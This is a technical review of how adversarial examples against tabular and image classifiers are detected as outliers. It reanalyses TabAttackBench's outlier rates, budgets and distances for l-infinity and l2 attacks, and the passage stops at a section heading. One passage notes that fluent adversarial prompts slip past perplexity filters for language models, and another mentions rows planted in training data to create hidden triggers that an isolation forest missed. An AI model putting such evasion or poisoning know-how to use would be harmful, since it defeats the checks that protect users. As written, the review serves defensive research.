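If nine of 999 training images are no more likely than the new one, its p-value is 0.01. Song and colleagues found that adversarial images mostly fell in low-probability regions. Li and colleagues pointed out that a generative model trained separately from the classifier can have very different features, so it can miss attacks that stay on the manifold. They therefore used one generative model as both classifier and detector, but their fully generative classifiers correctly classified fewer than half of the unaltered images on all ten classes of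 CIFAR-10.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) describes a more basic problem. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A detector that flags low likelihoods would therefore have rated the house numbers as more normal than the CIFAR-10 images.

This can happen even when the model is exactly right. With 30 independent standard normal features, real rows have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 30 from the mean, and likelihood rises as the distance falls. Foreign data with the same mean but half the standard deviation would average 7.5 and therefore have much higher likelihoods. A row that is exactly average in every column has a distance of 0 and the highest possible likelihood, but fewer than one in ten million real rows have a squared distance below 5, because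 there is so little volume near the mean.

Typicality tests were proposed in reply, and they flag likelihoods that are either unusually high or unusually low. In the example, a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate would pass squared distances between 16.8 and 47.0, whereas the usual one-sided test passes everything below 43.8. Li and colleagues suggested a similar second threshold but left it to future work. The outlier rates that He and colleagues define for tables are all one-sided, so an attack that pulled rows towards the average would lower its outlier rate while making the rows less typical.

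For text, the corresponding score is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a passage low probability. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) found that adversarial prompts containing machine-generated strings had very high perplexity. A simple threshold also flagged too many ordinary prompts, but taking prompt length into account helped. Later adversarial prompts in fluent language had much lower perplexity, so perplexity filters often missed them.

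### What no single score can do

Typicality tests still reduce an input to one number, and Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved that this permanently loses information. Unless the score nearly always identifies the input exactly, some other distribution produces scores with the same distribution as those of the ordinary data, so a detector that uses only the score will flag both at the same rate. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to show that at least two such distributions exist, and that a detector that uses only the score can't distinguish them from each other either.

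An outlier rate based on Mahalanobis distance can miss an obvious change in the data. If we moved every row of a Gaussian dataset onto a single straight line through the mean, keeping each row's Mahalanobis distance from the mean the same, a plot would immediately show that something was wrong. But the outlier rate at the 95% threshold would still be 5%.

Fang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that an algorithm learning a detector from ordinary data can't, in general, get close to the lowest achievable error for every kind of outlier, even with plenty of data. Learning becomes possible with restrictions on the set of candidate detectors or on how the ordinary and outlier distributions relate. A detector can still work well on particular data, but its success depends on assumptions that the ordinary data alone can't confirm.

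*Towards Robust Deep Learning* (Glazunov, 2025) responds to this limit by using generative models, whose structure supplies some of the missing assumptions. Glazunov found that both foreign and adversarial images tended to fall in "holes", empty regions of a generative model's latent space, and he built scores that could tell foreign images from adversarial ones, which an outlier rate alone doesn't do.

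### How far the detectors agree

No detector is consistently best, even on ordinary outliers in tables. *Tabular Data Adapters* (2025) lists results for twelve datasets, and seven different algorithms came first on at least one. A robust method related to the Mahalanobis detector came first on two. Rankings also change with the dataset in *From Zero to Hero* (2026), where nearest-neighbour distance beat isolation forest by 68.1 to 59.0 on a thyroid dataset but lost by 77.2 to 78.6 on a cardiology dataset.

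The ranking of detectors can also depend on the metric. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares scores for foreign images. In that comparison, a variant of hidden-layer Mahalanobis distance ranked 10.25 on average by ROC-AUC and 6.75 by false positive rate at a fixed threshold. Outlier rates use a fixed threshold, so a detector with a good ROC-AUC may not work well for measuring them.

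Results also conflict for malicious rows planted in training data, which are a different threat from adversarial examples. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) found that an isolation forest gave the planted rows the highest outlier scores in every experiment. In *CatBack* (2025), which plants rows in tabular data to create a hidden trigger, an isolation forest flagged about 2% of the normal rows and none of the planted ones.

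Few studies directly compare detectors on adversarial examples. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored tabular examples from all five attacks in *TabAttackBench* with several types of detector. Jaziri and colleagues compared several detectors on the same FGSM images and found that they agreed fairly well. Energy scores (computed from a classifier's outputs), Mahalanobis distance and a third score based on the classifier's activations all placed the FGSM images closer to ordinary CIFAR-10 images than they placed images of butterflies or handwritten digits. But all three scores relied on what a classifier had learned from the same data, so they weren't independent.

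Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) made the closest comparison for tabular data in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*. They ran seven attacks on four kinds of tree-based model and three datasets: Twitter users labelled as hateful or not, intensive-care patients, and video transmissions. Two attacks, boundary and HopSkipJump, start with a large change and reduce it by repeatedly querying the target model. The other five are transfer attacks, which build the adversarial example on a substitute model and then try it on the target.

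Itzhakev and colleagues scored the successful adversarial examples with an isolation forest and an autoencoder, each trained separately on the ordinary rows of each class. They matched the two detectors' false positive rates, which were all below 5%, so a looser threshold can't explain differences between the detectors' results.

| Dataset and attack | Flagged by isolation forest | Flagged by autoencoder |
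|---|---|---|
| Twitter, boundary | 100% | 50% |
| Twitter, transfer with randomly chosen features | 14–29% | 20–40% |
| Intensive care, boundary | 95–97% | 50–78% |
| Intensive care, HopSkipJump | 20–30% | Rarely above 10–15% |
| Video, all transfer attacks | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The detectors agree on some broad differences between attacks, but not on how large those differences are. For example, they detect the boundary attack much more easily than transfer attacks that choose features by importance. But on two of the Twitter models, the isolation forest flagged twice as many boundary examples as HopSkipJump examples, while the autoencoder flagged about half of each. The boundary examples the autoencoder flagged all came from one of the two classes.

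A third score in the same study disagrees more strongly. It uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Itzhakev and colleagues flagged an example if any feature's contribution fell outside the range found in ordinary training rows of the predicted class. For the boundary attack on one Twitter model, this rule flagged 26% of the examples, while the isolation forest flagged 100%. For one transfer attack on the video data, it flagged 90%, while the isolation forest and the autoencoder flagged almost none.

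The SHAP rates should be compared with the rate for clean rows. The Twitter data have 115 features and only about 400 training rows in the smaller class. An ordinary new row has a small chance of falling outside the observed range on each feature, so across 115 features, as many as half of all ordinary rows could fall outside the range on at least one.

Itzhakev and colleagues also found that comparing adversarial examples with their predicted class usually caught more of them than comparing them with all the data. In the most extreme case, the SHAP rate rose from 0% to 88%. Comparing by class makes sense because a rejected applicant whom an attack turns into an accepted one may still look like other rejected applicants. But part of the gain is automatic, because a single class has a narrower range than the whole dataset, so the rule will flag more ordinary rows too. For the same reason,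 it should never flag fewer adversarial examples than the broader rule, yet the reported rate fell in several cases, once from 100% to 81%. The two sets of figures must therefore differ in something besides the reference rows.

Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) had earlier compared detectors across perturbation sizes in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*. They attacked three kinds of tree ensemble on eight datasets, two of them made from images. For 500 correctly classified inputs at a time, they generated the closest possible adversarial examples in the l-infinity norm, then two more sets with budgets of two and five times the median smallest perturbation. They tested how well LOF, an isolation forest and other scores separated the adversarial examples from ordinary inputs.

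LOF and the isolation forest did poorly in most settings, but they improved on three datasets when the perturbations were largest. Devos and colleagues say these were the datasets with the fewest features, but the number of features can't be the whole explanation, because one of the three has 54 features and a dataset with 33 showed no such improvement.

Their own detector did better by examining the model instead of the row. It records which leaf an input reaches in each tree, then counts how many of those leaves differ from the ones reached by the most similar training example with the same predicted class. Even a small ensemble has far more possible combinations of leaves than a dataset has rows. Eight trees trained on a housing dataset with 20,600 rows have 385,214. An adversarial row can thus have ordinary values and still reach a combination that no training row reached, so the detection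 rate can be high even when the outlier rate is low.

Devos and colleagues also scored inputs by the model's uncertainty. On a speech dataset with five features, the average uncertainty was 0.68 for the closest adversarial examples, 0.017 for ordinary inputs and 0.008 for the largest perturbations. LOF and the isolation forest did best on the largest perturbations, but by the uncertainty score these looked more normal than real data. A comparison between a minimal-perturbation attack and a fixed-budget attack could therefore favour either one, depending on which of these detectors was used to compute the outlier rate.

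## What has been measured for l-infinity and l2 attacks?

L-infinity attacks have produced higher outlier rates than l2 attacks in almost every comparison. Most of the evidence comes from *TabAttackBench*, which tested five attacks on four models and eleven datasets. At one common set of budgets, each of the three l-infinity attacks had a higher outlier rate than both l2 attacks in 40 of the 44 combinations of model and dataset. The size of the gap is less certain, because many of the l2 attacks' "adversarial examples" are rows the attacks never altered.

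### How the benchmark works

Adult, COMPAS (criminal justice records) and Electricity mix numbers and categories. The other eight datasets contain only numbers: Higgs and MiniBooNE (particle physics), house_16H, jm1 (measurements of software code), BreastCancer, phoneme (speech), and red and white WineQuality. The datasets range from 569 rows to a million. He et al. trained on 70% of each dataset, kept 10% for validation and attacked the remaining 20%.

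The models were logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron (a small neural network), and two larger networks, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer, which use attention to relate columns to one another. Their accuracy before any attack ranged from 64% to 97%.

BIM and PGD took ten steps each, and DeepFool could take up to 50. The preprint reports using ten values of the constant c for Carlini-Wagner, with ten optimisation steps for each value, which is very few for an attack that works by gradual optimisation. Random Gaussian noise was a baseline.

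He and colleagues chose the perturbation budget ε by increasing it from 0.01 to 1 and noting where each attack's success rate levelled off. They then used the most common value for each attack: 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD, and 1 for DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the noise. Because DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for minimal perturbations, the budget can only cap the size of their perturbations.

### Outlier rates at the common budgets

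The ranges below cover the four models and come from the full results in the journal version.

| Dataset | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 73–100% | 73–100% | 39–100% | 14–16% | 20–57% | 20–23% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 99–100% | 6–9% | 24–51% | 77–79% |
| Electricity | 64–100% | 64–100% | 65–100% | 2–10% | 12–39% | 93–94% |
| Higgs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22–25% | 12–15% | 100% |
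| house_16H | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37–65% | 38–74% | 100% |
| jm1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 16–78% | 52–83% | 100% |
| MiniBooNE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 21–79% | 79–86% | 100% |
| BreastCancer | 100% | 92–100% | 100% | 67–92% | 68–93% | 100% |
| WineQuality-White | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 30–72% | 32–73% | 100% |
| WineQuality-Red | 99–100% | 82–100% | 92–100% | 18–22% | 16–30% | 99–100% |
| phoneme | 71–93% | 11–72% | 24–61% | 7–32% | 5–44% | 98–99% |

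Of the 132 outlier rates for l-infinity attacks, 86 are exactly 100%, so on much of the benchmark the rate doesn't distinguish these attacks from each other. Often it doesn't distinguish them from noise either. On the eight numerical datasets, the detector flagged at least 98% of the noisy rows, although the noise was generated without any information about the model. Features are scaled from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.3 is 30% of the range, and the detector flags almost any change of that size to every column.

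The results differ on Adult, where the noise moved rows by an average Euclidean distance of 0.72 and the detector flagged 20–23% of them. FGSM attacks on the multilayer perceptron moved rows by only 0.63, but the detector flagged 73%. The length of a perturbation alone therefore doesn't determine the outlier rate.

### Where the pattern breaks

On BreastCancer, jm1 and MiniBooNE, the l2 attacks still have lower outlier rates than the l-infinity attacks, but the rates are too high to call the attacks stealthy. Against TabTransformer, DeepFool moved MiniBooNE rows by an average of only 0.046, yet the detector flagged 86% of them. The detector flagged 14% of DeepFool's examples against the same model on Higgs.

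Small changes push BreastCancer rows out of the distribution, and near-duplicate columns are a more likely cause than the tight clustering that He and colleagues suggest. BreastCancer records the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei, and some of jm1's software measurements are calculated from others. A small change that breaks one of these relations can produce a very large Mahalanobis distance. Tight clustering can't be the full explanation, because Mahalanobis distance stays the same if we shrink the data and the perturbation together.

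Phoneme has only five features, and there an l-infinity attack can come out ahead. The results against TabTransformer were:

| Attack | Success rate | Average l2 distance | Outlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 63% | 0.57 | 82% |
| PGD | 85% | 0.44 | 24% |
| BIM | 86% | 0.38 | 11% |
| DeepFool | 86% | 0.31 | 29% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 31% | 0.10 | 15% |

BIM succeeded as often as DeepFool and moved rows farther, but its outlier rate was less than half of DeepFool's. Against FT-Transformer on the same data, BIM (29%) and PGD (27%) again had lower outlier rates than DeepFool (44%).

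The other two exceptions are weaker. On BreastCancer with FT-Transformer, the detector flagged 24 of BIM's 26 successful examples and 37 of DeepFool's 40, so the rates are nearly equal. On Adult with the multilayer perceptron, PGD's outlier rate was 39% and DeepFool's was 57%. But PGD's success rate there was only 29%, and the model already misclassified 17% of the rows before the attack.

### The charts use different budgets

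He and colleagues state that they used the common budgets for all their comparisons of imperceptibility, but their charts and accompanying text appear to report results at the budget where each attack levelled off on each model.

The distances on house_16H show this. With 16 features, an l-infinity attack can move a row by up to 1.2 in Euclidean distance when the budget is 0.3, and by up to 0.4 when it is 0.1. The text gives distances of 0.91–0.95 for logistic regression and TabTransformer but 0.29–0.36 for the other two models. The list of budgets for individual models has 0.3 for the first two models and 0.1 for the other two. In the full results, where the budget is 0.3 throughout, FGSM's distance for the multilayer perceptron is 1.01.

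This changes the outlier rates in both directions:

| Attack, model and dataset | Budget listed for that model | Rate in the chart | Rate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, multilayer perceptron, Adult | 1 | About 100% | 39% |
| FGSM, logistic regression, phoneme | 0.5 | 100% | 72% |
| FGSM, TabTransformer, Electricity | 0.1 | 88% | 100% |
| BIM, FT-Transformer, Higgs | 0.07 | 63% | 100% |

The commonly quoted outlier rates for l-infinity attacks, about 100% on Adult and 60–88% on Electricity, come from the charts. At a budget of 0.3, they become 39–100% and 64–100%. For Carlini-Wagner, the rates in the charts are 14–34% on Adult, 6–9% on COMPAS and 2–9% on Electricity. Only the Adult range changes much, to 14–16%.

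At least one of the benchmark's conclusions results from the unequal budgets. He et al. found that PGD often produces the most distant adversarial examples. Their most extreme case among the numerical datasets is BreastCancer with FT-Transformer, where PGD's average distance was 2.11 with a listed budget of 1, and BIM's was 0.34 with a listed budget of 0.1. At a common budget of 0.3, the distances were 0.89 for PGD, 0.57 for BIM and 1.48 for FGSM. At that budget, PGD's examples were closer to the originals than FGSM's for every model on all eight numerical datasets. But PGD moved rows much farther than FGSM when it attacked neural networks on Adult and COMPAS, because it also changed the one-hot columns.

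A larger budget doesn't always make an attack succeed more often. BIM's success rate against FT-Transformer on MiniBooNE fell from 100% to about 40% as the budget rose. The drop disappeared when He and colleagues used smaller steps and 20 iterations instead of ten, so it was caused by how they had tuned the attack.

### Unaltered rows among the adversarial examples

Carlini-Wagner often fails, but its low outlier rates exclude the failed attempts. On BreastCancer with the multilayer perceptron, it succeeded on 103 of 114 rows. The reported outlier rate of 92.23% is 95 out of 103, and no whole number of rows out of 114 gives that figure.

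The successes, however, include rows that the model got wrong before the attack. The journal version defines an adversarial example as an altered version of a correctly classified row, but the numbers don't follow this definition:

| Carlini-Wagner attack on | Wrong before | Wrong after | Average l2 distance | Outlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, phoneme | 29.1% | 29.1% | 0.0000 | 6.7% |
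| Logistic regression, jm1 | 19.3% | 19.3% | 0.0000 | 15.5% |
| Logistic regression, COMPAS | 33.5% | 35.5% | 0.0017 | 8.2% |
| Multilayer perceptron, Adult | 16.6% | 24.1% | 0.0000 | 16.0% |
| FT-Transformer, COMPAS | 31.4% | 50.7% | 0.0000 | 6.3% |

In the first two rows, the attack achieved nothing, so its outlier rate is a clean rate, measured on inputs that the model misclassified without any attack. The low rates on COMPAS are also mostly clean rates, so they are weak evidence about the attack's stealth. The last two rows are odd because an average change that rounds to zero shouldn't make a model misclassify another 19% of its inputs, and the published results don't explain how it did.

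To get the published rates, He and colleagues must have measured distance from the mean or some other fixed reference, despite the formula they print for the outlier rate. A detector that measured displacement from the original row couldn't have flagged 6.7% of phoneme rows that had hardly moved.

DeepFool's results contain the same unaltered rows. On phoneme with logistic regression, it succeeded on 1,080 rows, of which the model had already misclassified 314. The other 766 are 70.93% of the successes, which is also the percentage of features that the benchmark reports DeepFool changed. Presumably, DeepFool changed every feature in those 766 rows and none in the 314. He and colleagues interpret DeepFool's lower percentages of changed features as a sign of selectivity, but in this case the percentage only reflects the share of successful rows that the model had classified correctly before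 the attack.

FGSM, by contrast, alters even the rows that the model already misclassifies, so a fair comparison excludes the rows that DeepFool left unaltered. On jm1 with logistic regression, DeepFool had 748 successes, and the detector flagged 386 of them. The model had already misclassified 419 of the 748, and the Carlini-Wagner results show that the detector flags 65 of those 419 when they are unaltered. Of the remaining 329 rows, which DeepFool did alter, the detector flagged 321, or 98%, compared with the reported rate of 52%.

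The same calculation works for logistic regression on four other datasets. It gives a range where Carlini-Wagner altered a few rows, because the exact number of unaltered rows that were flagged is unknown.

| Dataset | Unaltered share of DeepFool's successes | Reported outlier rate | Rate among altered rows | FGSM's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jm1 | 56% | 52% | 98% | 100% |
| MiniBooNE | 23% | 79% | 94–100% | 100% |
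| COMPAS | 34% | 45% | 64–67% | 100% |
| Adult | 20% | 52% | 61–65% | 100% |
| phoneme | 29% | 24% | 31% | 72% |

DeepFool's advantage over FGSM nearly disappears on jm1 and MiniBooNE, but it remains on the other three datasets and on Higgs. Even if the detector flagged none of the unaltered Higgs rows, DeepFool's rate among the altered ones would be at most 19%, compared with 100% for FGSM. The l-infinity attacks do produce more outliers on most of these datasets, but the difference is smaller than in the published rates.

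### Do more successful attacks produce more outliers?

He and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each attack's success rate and its outlier rate across models and datasets. It was 0.43 for PGD, 0.28 for FGSM, 0.22 for both BIM and Carlini-Wagner, and −0.21 for DeepFool. They conclude that some attacks become less stealthy as they become more successful, but that DeepFool doesn't.

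This is weak evidence. With 44 points, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.30 in either direction to differ from zero at the usual 5% level, even if we treat four models trained on the same data as independent. Only PGD's correlation is that large. The correlations also compare different datasets, so they don't show what happens when an attacker attacks one model more strongly. The results from changing the attack budget are more direct evidence. BIM's outlier rate on Higgs, for example, rose from 63% to 100%.

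The benchmark's overall ranking has a separate problem. He and colleagues plot each attack's success rate against its Imperceptibility Score, a combined measure on which lower scores mean stealthier attacks. They call an attack perceptible if it scores above 0.181, which they describe as the lowest score for noise. They therefore class FGSM, BIM and PGD as effective but perceptible, and most DeepFool results as effective and imperceptible.

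In the journal version's full results, though, noise gets scores as low as 0.044, and the highest score for any attack is 0.179. By the stated threshold, every attack and the noise would count as imperceptible. The threshold probably comes from the preprint, which gives the same value but rescales the components with a logarithm. The classification may still be roughly right, but it needs a new threshold.

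### The 2024 study of average distances

An earlier study by He and colleagues reports the average deviation of the adversarial examples instead of an outlier rate. It covers five datasets (Adult, German Credit, COMPAS, Diabetes and Breast Cancer) and three models: logistic regression, a linear support vector classifier and a multilayer perceptron. The results for the multilayer perceptron were:

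| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.078 | 0.079 | 0.028 | 0.286 |
| German Credit | 0.165 | 0.160 | 0.100 | 0.472 |
| COMPAS | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.086 |
| Diabetes | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.281 | 0.355 | 0.062 | 0.417 |

Carlini-Wagner had the lowest deviation in nine of the ten comparisons on this model and logistic regression. He and colleagues excluded its results on the support vector classifier, where it succeeded less than 30% of the time. DeepFool had the lowest deviation on that classifier for all five datasets, but it deviated more than FGSM in seven of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The study's summary that FGSM and PGD consistently deviate more doesn't match its results.

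DeepFool often failed to find small changes. On Adult with the multilayer perceptron, its average Euclidean distance was 0.96, compared with 0.57 for FGSM. In one COMPAS example, it changed an 80-year-old with no prior offences into an 18-year-old with 38, and also changed the person's race. In *TabAttackBench*, where DeepFool worked directly on the model's raw outputs, its distance on Adult with a multilayer perceptron was 0.36. An attack's name and norm are therefore a poor guide to how far it moves a row, because the implementation and settings also matter.

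The study's sensitivity and deviation figures for Diabetes can't both follow their printed formulas, and the deviation figures are more likely to be wrong. If the eight features range from 0 to 1, their variances add up to at most 2, so a perturbation's Mahalanobis distance is at least its Euclidean length divided by √2. FGSM's perturbations against logistic regression have an average length of 0.78, so their average Mahalanobis distance would be at least 0.55, but the study reports 0.14.

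A likely explanation is that the code used the covariance matrix without inverting it. Adult's four numerical features (age, capital gain, capital loss and weekly hours) have standard deviations of roughly 0.19, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.13 on a 0-to-1 scale. If FGSM moves each by its full budget of 0.3 and we ignore correlations, the uninverted formula gives

0.3 × √(0.19² + 0.07² + 0.09² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.08

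which is close to the reported 0.079 for logistic regression. The correct formula divides by the standard deviations instead of multiplying by them, and gives about 6.

If this is what happened, the measure gives the most weight to changes in features that vary a lot, whereas Mahalanobis distance gives them the least. DeepFool's high values would then mean that it made large changes to widely varying features, including categorical ones, and not that its rows were less typical of the data than FGSM's.

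## Why do l-infinity attacks tend to land farther from the data?

Most of the gap in outlier rates between l-infinity and l2 attacks probably comes from the budget, although He et al. treat the higher rates as a characteristic of l-infinity attacks. Their l-infinity attacks use a fixed budget, while their l2 attacks stop soon after the prediction changes. A budget of 0.3 can be dozens of times what is needed to change a row's prediction, whereas the norm alone usually makes a perturbation 1.25 to 2 times as long. Directions in which the rows hardly vary can magnify either effect.

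### What the norm does by itself

Suppose a linear model gives a row with d features the score f(x) = w·x + b, and the sign of the score decides the class. To reach the decision boundary, a perturbation δ has to change the score by the margin m = |f(x)|. Two inequalities limit how much it can change the score:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖₁ · ‖δ‖∞

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The first limit is reached when δ points along w. The second is reached when every feature moves by the same amount, each in the direction that its weight favours. The smallest changes that reach the boundary are therefore

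smallest l2 change: ‖δ‖₂ = m / ‖w‖₂

smallest l-infinity change: ‖δ‖∞ = m / ‖w‖₁

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses the general version of this result. Its attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation in a chosen norm by treating the model as linear around the current point, as DeepFool does.

The l-infinity change moves all d features by m/‖w‖₁, so its Euclidean length is √d · m/‖w‖₁. Dividing this by the length of the l2 change gives the cost of the norm:

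norm factor = √d · ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁

The factor is 1 if all the weights have the same size, and it approaches √d if one weight is much larger than the others. In the second case, the l2 attack changes almost nothing except the one important feature, while the l-infinity attack moves every feature equally far, even though moving the others barely changes the output. For random Gaussian weights, ‖w‖₂ is about √d and ‖w‖₁ is about d√(2/π), so the factor is about √(π/2), or 1.25.

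The limits of 1 and √d also apply to nonlinear models. The smallest l-infinity perturbation is at least as long as the smallest l2 perturbation, which is by definition the shortest. It also can't move any feature by more than the length of the smallest l2 perturbation, so with d features it is at most √d times as long.

Croce and Hein report the average size of the smallest perturbations that FAB found in each norm on the same image models. Multiplying the l-infinity figure by √d gives the greatest Euclidean length those perturbations could have had on average. Some of the models underwent adversarial training, meaning their training data included adversarial examples.

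| Model | Smallest l-infinity change | Its greatest possible length | Smallest l2 change | Norm factor, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ordinary training | 0.066 | 1.85 | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| Handwritten digits, trained against l2 attacks | 0.170 | 4.76 | 2.24 | 2.1 |
| Handwritten digits, trained against l-infinity attacks | 0.326 | 9.13 | 1.12 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.006 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 1.6 |
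| CIFAR-10, trained against l2 attacks | 0.019 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l-infinity attacks | 0.024 | 1.33 | 0.73 | 1.8 |

The factor could in theory have reached 28 for images with 784 features and 55 for images with 3,072, but it is at or below about 2 for five of the six models. The sixth still fits the formula, because training a linear model against l-infinity attacks penalises ‖w‖₁, which favours a few large weights.

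### What the fixed budget adds

FGSM moves every feature by ε no matter how close the boundary is. With 16 features and a budget of 0.3, its step has a Euclidean length of 0.3 × √16 = 1.2. If the boundary is 0.2 away, the step is six times as long as it had to be.

For a linear model this ratio splits exactly into two parts. Let ε* = m/‖w‖₁ be the smallest l-infinity budget that reaches the boundary. Then

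(length of the FGSM step) / (smallest l2 change) = norm factor × (ε / ε*)

With Gaussian weights, the sixfold excess is 1.25 from the norm times 4.8 from the budget.

The benchmark's logistic regressions are linear, so the same split gives a rough idea of their results. The table below estimates the smallest l-infinity budget that an average row would have needed. The estimate assumes a norm factor of 1.25 and starts from the average length of DeepFool's changes to the rows it altered, which is close to the smallest l2 change for a linear model.

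| Dataset | Features | DeepFool's average length | Estimated budget needed | 0.3 as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs | 28 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 56 |
| MiniBooNE | 50 | 0.17 | 0.030 | 9.9 |
| WineQuality-Red | 11 | 0.18 | 0.067 | 4.4 |
| BreastCancer | 30 | 0.34 | 0.077 | 3.9 |
| house_16H | 16 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 2.1 |
| WineQuality-White | 11 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 1.7 |
| phoneme | 5 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 1.0 |

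The real weights may not resemble Gaussian ones. On Higgs this hardly matters, because even with the norm factor at its limit of √28, the budget would still be 13 times what the average row needed. On house_16H and WineQuality-White, the norm could explain the whole difference in length. The estimate for phoneme agrees with the attack's results. A typical requirement of 0.31 means a budget of 0.3 should work on about half the rows, and FGSM changed the prediction for 52% of the phoneme rows that the model had classified correctly.

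Phoneme also comes closest to a comparison at equal perturbation length. FGSM's perturbations averaged 0.65 and DeepFool's 0.55, but the detector flagged 72% of FGSM's successes and 31% of the rows that DeepFool altered. The model had already misclassified 314 of FGSM's 714 successes before the attack, and FGSM pushed those rows further into the wrong class. Even if the detector flagged all 314, it must have flagged half of the other 400. Length alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap on phoneme, although the average doesn't show how DeepFool's lengths vary from row to row.

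Devos and colleagues' experiment on tree ensembles gives separate evidence about the budget. They used the l-infinity norm throughout, and on three datasets the local outlier factor and the isolation forest detected adversarial examples better when only the perturbation size increased.

### How length turns into distance from the data

A perturbation adds δᵀΣ⁻¹δ to the squared Mahalanobis distance, plus a cross term that depends on where the row started. If an attack moves each feature by ε and the signs are random, the cross term averages zero and so do the products of different features. What remains is

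average increase in D² = ε² · tr(Σ⁻¹) = ε² · (1/λ₁ + … + 1/λ_d)

The λs are the variances along the principal components, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because the formula adds up the reciprocals of the variances, the narrowest directions contribute the most. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.9, the narrow direction holds 5% of the variance but contributes 95% of the increase.

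For ten independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the trace of the inverse covariance matrix is 1,000. A budget of 0.3 therefore adds 90 to the squared distance, which averages 10 for ordinary rows. The 95% threshold is 18.3, so nearly every perturbed row counts as an outlier. A budget of 0.03 adds only 0.9 and raises the outlier rate from 5% to about 8%.

The increase depends on the square of the length, so in the example with 16 features, the norm's factor of 1.25 becomes 1.6 and the budget's factor of 4.8 becomes 23.

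An l2 perturbation of length L in a random direction adds L² · tr(Σ⁻¹)/d to D² on average, the same as a random sign step of that length. Random noise avoids this problem only if it is smaller in directions where the data vary little. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) makes image classifiers more robust with noise of this kind, whose covariance is σ² times that of the surrounding data. If the data's covariance were the same everywhere, such noise would add σ²d to D² on average, no matter how little the data vary in some directions.

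But attacks don't choose random directions, so the norm can matter by much more than a factor of 1.25. Consider two independent features, a wide one with a standard deviation of 1 and a narrow one with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model gives one a weight of 10 and the other a weight of 1, and the margin is 1.

| Which feature has the large weight? | D² added by the smallest l2 change | D² added by the smallest l-infinity change |
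|---|---|---|
| The wide one | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| The narrow one | 0.98 | 0.83 |

In both rows the l-infinity change is 1.29 times as long as the l2 change. But when the model mostly uses the wide feature, the l-infinity attack adds over 40 times as much to the squared distance as the l2 attack does, because it moves the narrow feature as far as the wide one, even though moving the narrow feature barely affects the prediction. When the model mostly uses the narrow feature, the l2 attack changes almost nothing else and ends up slightly farther from the data than the l-infinity attack.

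The norm therefore has little effect through the length of the perturbation, but it can matter a lot when a table has narrow columns that the model hardly uses. This may have happened with logistic regression on phoneme. If TabTransformer instead relies heavily on the narrow columns, that could explain why BIM had a lower outlier rate than DeepFool against it on the same data, despite moving rows farther.

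### When l2 attacks land far out too

An l2 attack has to move a row a long way if the decision boundary is far from it. Against logistic regression, DeepFool moved the rows it altered by an average of 0.34 on BreastCancer, 15 times as far as on Higgs.

An attack can also land far from the data after a very short step if the model's weights steer it along directions in which the data vary little. DeepFool moved MiniBooNE rows by only about 0.05 against TabTransformer, but most of them became outliers. A step of 0.05 adds 50 to the squared distance if it follows a direction in which the data have a standard deviation of about 0.007. Near-duplicate columns create such directions because the difference between them hardly varies.

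Accurate models have a reason to use narrow directions. If two Gaussian classes share a covariance matrix Σ and have means μ₀ and μ₁, the best linear classifier has weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

A small difference between the classes is more informative in directions where the data vary little, so the classifier gives it a larger weight. The smallest l2 perturbation follows these weights, which moves the example away from most of the data.

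Research on neural networks provides similar evidence. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that adversarial perturbations lay mostly along the middle and lowest principal components of the training data, with very little along the top ones. *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) cites Hendrycks and Gimpel's earlier finding that adversarial images vary more than clean ones along the later components. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) measured perturbations in the Euclidean norm and split them into parts along and away from the manifold of natural images. The part along the manifold contributed only a tiny share of the effect on the classification. A minimal l2 attack minimizes the length of the perturbation, but its objective doesn't require the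 result to stay near the data.

Poor optimisation is another cause. Croce and Hein point out that DeepFool searches for the boundary quickly, with nothing to keep it close to the original input. On ordinary models, its l2 perturbations were 13% longer than FAB's for handwritten digits and 33% longer for CIFAR-10. On the digit model trained against l-infinity attacks, they were 4.4 times as long.

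### Clipping and fractional categories

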